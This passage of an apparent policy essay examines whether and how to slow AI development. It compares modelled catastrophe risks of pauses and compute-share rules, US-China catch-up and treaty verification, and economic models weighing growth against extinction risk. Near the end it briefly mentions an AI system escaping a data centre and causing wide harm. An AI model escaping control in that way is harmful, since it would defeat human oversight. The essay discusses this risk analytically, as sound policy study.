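In these results, extra time lowers the risk only a little unless safety research also gets more compute. A pause in which all compute serves customers lowers the risk by only 12 points, while raising safety's share from 5% to 25% without any delay lowers it by 29. Minimum compute shares both add time and give safety research more compute, and they lower the risk by 59 points. Under them, about 25% of compute goes to safety, 67% to customers and 8% to capability research. They are also among the less costly rules for the economy, because customers get more compute than before.

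If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by about 5 points because they make take-off last longer. The wait before new models do research raises it by 17 points because it adds most of its time near the end, when models are most dangerous.

The monthly limit does badly here because Gan assumes companies would go at full speed until they reached it, then slow down just enough to stay under it, and so spend a long time with dangerous models. At half the central productivity, they would take 25 months longer than at full speed, and at a quarter, 52 months longer. Companies could instead meet the same limit by learning first, which would leave far less risk. So a government that set such a limit would need to care how companies met it.

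The poor result for the wait is also inconclusive, because Gan assumes in the main scenario that stronger AI and more compute don't make safety research more productive. If growing compute does make it more productive, the wait lowers the risk by 36 points. Extra time near the end is valuable if AI is by then good at making AI safe. The automated researchers give some reason for hope, but so far they have worked only on faults that people already knew how to test for.

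## Would rivals cancel the effect of a slowdown?

The United States could probably slow AI research for six months to a year before China caught up. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation, and Beijing has so far agreed only to talk.

### How a slowdown in one place can fail

A company that slows down alone soon falls behind its competitors. If it leads by less than a month, a two-month pause lets them overtake it. They may care less about safety, and take-off starts about when it would have anyway. A law that slowed every American company would keep them from overtaking one another, but foreign companies could still overtake them. If China reached superintelligence first, Americans would have given up income without gaining any safety.

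President Trump has refused to slow down for this reason, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argues that countries in a tight race will abandon caution, so every month of lead matters for safety. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader eventually uses some of that time to be careful.

### How long would China take to catch up?

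The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Chinese companies would soon have less to copy, because much of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and using methods that American researchers discovered.

*Agreements Have a Clock* shows how the two estimates fit together. In Gan's model, copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as China gets closer. Let u be China's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment America halts. Then, if China had been keeping pace until then,

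catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

China makes up a six-month lead in six months if it copies nothing, in about eight months if copying and its own research contribute equally, and in about 12 months if copying contributes four times as much as its own research.

Gan used the one-year estimate to calculate how much China copies, so the result isn't independent evidence for that estimate. China's commerce ministry denies that Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). If the ministry is right and these companies also copy little in other ways, China could catch up in closer to six months.

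### What if America slows and China doesn't?

Gan also estimates the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe while China goes at full speed. Gan again assumes that a full-speed American take-off has a 75% risk, and that China learns about safety half as fast as America. The middle column gives the risk if the danger ends when one country completes take-off, perhaps because its AI can stop the other country's. The last column gives the risk if the other country goes on to complete take-off too.

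| American policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| A year's pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Minimum shares, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Wait before new models may do AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly limit on danger | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies can make things worse than racing. They slow America most near the end of take-off, which gives China time to catch up, so both countries have extremely dangerous models at once. A government worried about China would therefore do better to slow down early or throughout.

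The last column shows that most of the remaining danger comes from China, where American law doesn't apply. This is a serious problem for any one-sided slowdown. Sharing safety research would help. If China adopted half of America's safety progress, the risk after a year's pause would fall from 94% to 47%.

### Is compute a bigger advantage than the lead?

In the Forethought article *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America can slow AI development without losing its lead because its main advantage is computing power. America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more companies share the American total.

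At a research elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute and equally good models does research about 1.9 times as fast (3.5^0.5). The American laboratory could cut its research compute to twice its rival's, lose about a quarter of its speed and still do research 1.4 times as fast as the rival. It could use the freed compute for safety and security. Parrack adds that going slower might not set a laboratory back much anyway, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

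America could also run far more AI than China. Suppose China has one unit of compute, America has nine, and each puts half a unit into research. China would then have half a unit left for running finished models, and America would have 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

The exact ratios are uncertain. The research advantage would be 1.5 times with an elasticity of 0.3 and 2.4 times with 0.7. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also put the compute advantage at roughly ten to one, but another estimate from the AI Futures Project gives China about 15% of the world's AI compute and countries other than the United States and China 10%. That implies an American advantage of five to one, which would reduce the 17 to nine but still leave America well ahead.

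Copying is a bigger difficulty. Parrack expects America's lead over China to grow if America keeps twice as much research compute. But China also advances by copying, so the lead could shrink even while American research is faster.

Parrack's figures also fit badly with the one-year catch-up time. They imply that a Chinese laboratory's own research runs at about half the American speed, whereas Gan calculates only 13%. With research at half speed and a six-month lead, Gan's model gives a catch-up time of about seven months. Unless Chinese laboratories have serious handicaps besides limited compute, a year is probably too optimistic.

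Theft could suddenly remove the lead, as Parrack acknowledges, because American laboratories are not on course to keep out a foreign government's hackers. If a Chinese laboratory with 3.5 times less compute stole the model and research methods that start take-off, it would need about 26 months to complete take-off. An American laboratory would need 18 months at full speed but 28 under the minimum compute shares described earlier, so the limit would let the Chinese laboratory finish first. Regulators would have to relax the limit, or protect the models much better before imposing it.

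Someone who stole a model still couldn't steal the chips, so America would keep its advantage in running AI. Slowing down could also protect America's lead. The AI Futures Project argues that if companies improved their security while going slower, America might be further ahead when models became superhuman than if it had raced with models that China could steal.

### When does competition raise the risk?

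In 2016, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published an early model in which teams racing to build AI each decide how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them increase the danger. Better information about one another's abilities also increases it, because teams that know the race is close give up more safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same resources are spread over more companies, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once there are enough companies, they race even though each expects the AI they are trying to build to leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

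Giving every company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. Extra resources increase the risk when there are many companies but can reduce it when there are few, because some of the resources go to safety. Cutting compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few companies, unless the rule protects safety research, for example by requiring that a minimum share of compute go to it.

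Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without a government making them. Each can go at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the better model gets ahead of safety, and it would end both companies' profits. The outcome depends on two conditions:

- Pacing can last if h is at least (1 − g) × (a − b).
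- Racing can last if h is at most (1 − g) × a.

Here h measures the danger of racing, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b. If a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, the companies race when h is below 0.5 and pace when it is above 1. When h is between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, because each company will race if it expects the other to, even though both would be better off pacing.

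Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.75, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because a company that keeps pace with safety now gives up less growth. At a constant danger of 0.7, either racing or pacing could last previously, but racing would no longer last.

The companies in this model care only about profit, so they would race at levels of danger that the public might find unacceptable. This is a good reason for governments to step in even when companies could slow down by themselves.

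Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe makes racing more likely. The harm falls on both sides whoever deploys the AI, so it cancels out when each decides whether to move first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes everyone safer, at least until its rival catches up. That seems closer to America's position while it has a clear lead. Tan's model better describes rivals who are nearly equal and who each expect the other to go ahead regardless.

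Secrecy also makes racing more likely. If companies can see each other's models only after release, a rival that secretly speeds up can build a lead before anyone responds, and the slowdown may collapse if that delay is too long. Inspectors inside companies could shorten the delay.

But transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper, Fudenberg and Koh study companies that must decide whether to stop for good. If the companies have little trust that their rivals are rational, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make stopping harder, because each company prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

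There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponents did, and unsafe development persisted even when it carried substantial personal risk. The experiment is only a rough guide to how governments would behave, but it suggests that a country losing its lead may become less careful.

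### What could an agreement with China add?

An agreement would mainly make a longer slowdown possible. In Gan's model, if the first country to complete take-off ends the danger, a one-year pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, only slightly below the 29% when America pauses alone. But the two countries can extend a joint pause, and the risk falls to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. If both countries eventually complete take-off, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

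*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner calling the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply that the winner of a race might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that cooperation would be much less risky than racing.

Either country could still gain by cheating. In an example Gan gives with invented values, an agreement that both sides keep is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and successful cheating 3.2. If a country is caught in time, its rival resumes development and both return to the race. Cheating therefore has no higher expected value than keeping the agreement once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. That chance is enough to deter a government that compares expected values, but a government that cheated anyway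 would succeed about two times in three.

Growing compute shortens the warning of cheating, so inspectors would have to work faster the longer a pause lasted. The table shows how quickly, on average, they would need to find violations to keep the chance at 32%.

| Time since the pause began | Time for China to overtake by cheating | Average time to find a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 31 months |
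| 6 months | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 months | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Faster detection costs more. With Gan's assumed costs, neither country would pay for an average detection time below 18 months, so the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last at least 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting. A two-month delay in responding to a violation would cut the 18.9 months to 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, cooperation would be worth more and could last 25.5 months.

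These dates shouldn't guide a real treaty, because they depend on the values Gan chose. If we instead use the very high catastrophe risks from the take-off model, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that America would rather let China cheat than resume development, so its threat to resume would not be believable.

Gan's finding that inspections must get faster as compute grows is more robust. It holds under every tested set of assumptions that gives inspectors any time to respond. Inspectors have less time from the start when rivals are closer. If China had as much compute as America but was still six months behind, it could overtake America in 4.4 months. In the model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so a freeze on new chips would stop it from shrinking. This strengthens Forethought's argument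 for limiting chips first in a long agreement.

### How has China responded?

In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

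State media went further. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) concluded that the American companies wanted to protect their market dominance. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the same newspaper, quoted experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his programming skills within a year, but sees no point in holding back because other companies would carry on. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone.

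The two governments have nevertheless started to cooperate a little. After a summit in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but neither step limits development.

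Senior Chinese advisers were still rejecting a slowdown in December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount." Gao wants regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back.

An agreement that limited frontier research but let both countries use existing AI freely might be easier for China to accept. A JPMorganChase report finds that China's strategy depends more on spreading AI through its economy than on having the most capable models. But Chinese leaders would probably reject even this agreement if they thought its purpose was to keep China behind.

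Export controls therefore involve a trade-off. In Gan's model, China takes 12 months to catch up. Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter raises that to 13.5 months, while halving its rate of copying raises it to 14.9. So better security against theft and copying would delay China more than a moderate tightening of chip controls, and would probably do less to convince Beijing that slowing down is a way to contain China.

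## How much growth is it worth giving up for a lower risk of catastrophe?

A one-year delay that left people permanently 1% poorer would be worthwhile if it cut everyone's risk of death by about 0.3 percentage points. This estimate uses the value American regulators place on a life and counts only lost income. The required reduction rises to about 3 points if AI would otherwise bring growth of 15% a year. It can change far more if superintelligence would let people live for centuries, or if the calculation includes future generations.

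### The price of a 1% risk

Governments weigh money against small risks of death when they set rules on road safety or pollution. American agencies typically spend up to about $10 million to prevent one death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies that figure to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $86,000).

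We can use the same price to calculate how much a delay must reduce the risk to justify the lost income. Suppose a one-year delay permanently lowers income by 1%, or $860 a year. If people discount later losses by 3% a year, after allowing for income growth, all the future losses are worth $860 ÷ 0.03, or about $29,000 today. Dividing by $10 million gives a required risk reduction of 0.29 percentage points. The next table gives the required reduction for the other delays considered earlier.

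| Growth once better AI arrives | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 5% | 0.7 points | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 15% | 3.1 points | 5.9 points | 12.5 points |

The break-even depends heavily on the discount rate. For the mildest case, it is 0.9 points at a 1% rate and 0.2 points at 5%. The figures for 15% growth are probably too high, because people who had become that rich would miss a given share of their income less and would value their lives more.

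In Gan's model, a well-used one-year pause cuts a 75% risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, far more than any figure in the table. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% would need the pause to remove nearly a third of it in the mildest case. With 15% growth at stake, even removing the whole risk would not justify the pause on these terms.

Jones also asks how much to spend on reducing the risk if companies are going to develop AI anyway. In the central case, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%. It is zero in a third of them, because the risk is tiny or the money achieves too little. Gilson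 (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports the conclusion as at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

These percentages look too high given the dollar value Jones places on a life. In the central case, spending a year's GDP costs each person $86,000 and lowers the risk of catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 to them. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, return about 40 cents each. The model appears to measure spending in ten-year units and the value of life in one-year units, which makes life look ten times too valuable. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the central case is zero.

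Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. At a 5% risk, the low end of the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, the corrected calculation gives about 8% of GDP a year. The result depends mainly on how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would also slow capability research a little by making compute more expensive.

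### How much is extra income worth to people who are already rich?

Putting a fixed price on life works for small risks and modest changes in income. For larger ones, how much growth is worth giving up depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should go on using AI if it raises growth to 10% a year but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction.

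Richer people have more to lose by dying, so a year of life becomes worth more compared with a year's spending. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person spends in a year. People should stop using the AI when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's spending = growth from AI ÷ yearly chance of extinction

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10, so people should carry on until a year of life is worth ten years' spending. With a 2% risk, it is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years' spending, so people should stop at once.

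The time it takes to get from six to ten depends on γ, a parameter that measures how fast extra income loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | How long to use the AI | Spending at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
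| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. At γ = 2, if the average American's well-being today is 6, the ceiling is 7, so unlimited income tomorrow would raise well-being by only a sixth. If the economy would otherwise never grow again, that gain would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide half of the gain without AI, so the maximum acceptable risk falls to about 7%.

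At γ = 1, utility has no ceiling, so unlimited income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and economists often use values of γ above 1.

Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. At γ = 2, someone who spends half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times what they spend in a year. At a 2% yearly risk, that person would want to keep using the AI for more than five years, while the average American would want to stop immediately. This assumes that the poorer person's income also grows by 10% a year, which is doubtful if most of the gains go to owners of capital.

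Jones describes the yearly risks as made up, so the table illustrates the trade-off and is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. His model also allows only a choice between using AI and stopping, with no chance to make it safer first. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

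### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's caution largely disappears if AI also helps people live longer. In a second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk they should accept, with and without a medical breakthrough that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and longer lives |
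|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year and has a 1% chance of dying each year effectively discounts it by 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers that to 1.5%, which makes the person's future a third more valuable. That gain justifies up to a 25% risk of catastrophe, even if income never changes.

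Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. At γ = 2 with unlimited income, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would also live longer and, in Jones's model, there would be more of them.

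These results depend on AI being the only way to get the longer lives. They also compare having AI with never having it, whereas a delay only postpones the medical gains. The loss from a delay falls on the people who die before those gains arrive.

About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about another 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. In the mildest case, that raises the break-even reduction from 0.3 points to about 1. The 62 million figure is an upper limit on the deaths from waiting a year, since no technology would reach every patient immediately.

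### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument about longer lives much further. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. People today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore increases average life expectancy if

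(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Discounting matters nearly as much. At a rate of 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44%, because years in the distant future count for little.

The launch test compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time and asks how long to wait before launching. The table shows some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

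| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk very little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

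In this model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 2.4 percentage points when the risk is already low, or about 2 points when it is 20%. This demanding standard depends on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which gives people an average of 40 remaining years. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that only about one person in 130 dies each year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so less than a third as many people would die during a short wait as the model implies.

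Correcting this lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years at today's death rate, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at higher rates as they age.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study the system they need to make safe. In one version, the risk falls by 5% a year until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines only loosely. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before safety progress slows again. The best pause after AGI arrives is nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%.

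If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would do best at either of these risks to have it immediately instead of after the five years of slower research. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it at full scale.

Changing the death rate affects the length of the brief pause less than it affects the simple model's result. Even if people almost stopped dying before the launch, the pause for a 20% starting risk would lengthen only from 9 to 16 months, because most of the safety progress comes early. But for a 50% starting risk, it would lengthen from 16 months to more than six years. The advice therefore depends mainly on Bostrom's assumption that there will be a burst of safety progress. This is plausible, since researchers learn more from a real system than from guesses about one, but they might also find problems that take years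 to solve.

AGI in this sense would probably arrive during take-off, so a pause at that point would lengthen take-off. Bostrom argues against slowing AI before then, but his argument allows for slowing it afterwards. He also thinks the length of the pause should depend on safety tests. In a version where researchers start out unsure how dangerous the system is, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%.

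He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. For example, an early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to pause later, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to the launch test

The launch test adds up expected years of life, regardless of who gets them. A policy that was certain to kill 96% of people would therefore pass if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years a person, which is more than 40. Few people would think it right to kill nearly everyone so that a small minority could live longer.

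The surgery comparison is partly a reply to this, because everyone takes the same gamble and nobody is chosen to die for somebody else's benefit. Bostrom also accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he includes a model in which each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. The acceptable risk is lower in that model, but it is still above 50% in his main example, which also assumes that life after the launch is much better than life today.

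People have different amounts to lose, which weakens the comparison. An 80-year-old with heart disease might gain from an immediate launch of superintelligence that would be a very bad bet for a healthy child. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, including the old, the sick and the poor, favours launching sooner.

Surgeons also need their patients' consent, and Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that developers should have informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that most people would think it crazy to ask what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

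Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, even though extinction would also prevent future people from living. Bostrom anticipates this, saying that he chose the limit deliberately and that a full judgement would have to include what he leaves out. He planned a second analysis that counted future people but set it aside. Häggström still objects because policymakers may act on the published analysis alone.

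Jones's models have a related limitation. They treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would justify more caution.

Counting future generations can reverse Bostrom's advice. He cites a simple model by Binder (2021) in which the aim is for humanity to survive. In that model, waiting another year is worthwhile if the year's research lowers the AI risk by more than the chance of some other catastrophe during that year. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a 20% AI risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. The answers differ because Binder's model leaves out individual deaths and Bostrom's leaves out people who don't yet exist.

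### Can going faster lower the total risk?

Binder's rule favours a long wait only if the world is fairly safe in the meantime. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that it isn't, and that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress.

Their first argument concerns state hazard, the risk that builds up for as long as people live with a dangerous technology. Faster progress shortens every stage, so less of this risk builds up. Pethokoukis popularised the argument in *AI acceleration* with the example of a ten-step path to safe AI that people could complete in five years or in twenty. If each year carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 5% over five years and 18% over twenty.

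Stopping for good would be the worst choice, because a small yearly risk that never goes away eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

The second argument is that richer societies pay more for safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this formula:

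danger per year = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after spending on safety. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people change nothing, the danger doubles. If they give up 40% of what they could consume, the danger falls to 72% of its original level (2 × 0.6²), while their consumption is still 20% higher than before. Danger may therefore rise and then fall, as pollution has in some countries, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

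This is a strong argument against a permanent halt, but it applies much less to slowing a take-off, because it depends on safety measures advancing together with dangerous technology, or on governments responding sensibly to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which neither happens. Safety improves at a fixed pace whatever people do, while dangerous technology speeds up. Humanity might have survived at the original speed, but the acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Frontier AI may be closer to this case, because governments and safety researchers may not keep up with a fast take-off.

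The conclusion also changes if most of the danger is step hazard, the risk that comes from each experiment. If that risk is fixed, running the experiments faster doesn't change the total risk. The 2025 version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth increases this kind of risk if doubling the speed more than doubles the danger per year.

In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. Growth could still be too fast, however. Their argument supports speeding up AI only if most of the danger comes from the time people spend at each stage, and people who fear a fast take-off think most of it comes from moving through the stages quickly.

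### Learning about harms before they become permanent

All of these calculations assume the risk is known. In practice, people will learn more about it, and a slowdown could be useful because it gives them time to do so. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied this possibility in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). According to Jones's summary, they found that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are hard to reverse.

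Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of causing permanent harm equal to 20 years of its benefits. Using it immediately means an expected loss of two years' benefits. If a year's study would show whether the system is harmful, waiting gives up at most one year's benefits and is the better choice.

That conclusion depends on being able to learn by waiting. Joshua Gans's 2025 paper on learning about the harms of AI considers what happens when people learn by using the technology. If nobody can discover the harm without using the system, waiting a year means losing a year's benefits without learning anything about the harm. A small trial would be better. Letting 5% of customers use the system would reduce the expected harm to a tenth of a year's benefits, if the harm grows in proportion to use.

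Gans's point is a good reason to let companies release ordinary AI products before anyone has proved them safe. It applies less well to superintelligence, because a small trial may not limit the damage. A system that could escape from one data centre might do as much harm as one with a billion users.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and it can't undo what it has done. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society because it receives a large share of the gains or doesn't bear all the harm.

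They conclude that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it ran the company itself with the information it has, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The company can go more slowly. If a company that is more willing to take risks than the public still holds back, it has probably learned something worrying, and the public would want it to hold back too.

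Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. Among policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A regulator that promised to pause for exactly two years, for example, might find after six months that the evidence favours a shorter or longer pause. The result still holds if the extra time also lets researchers make the technology safer.

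Officials would come close to this policy if they limited research compute and revised the limit every few months, after hearing from inspectors inside the companies. But the model has only one company, so it offers no guidance on rivals that ignore the limit. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit and wants what is best for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.
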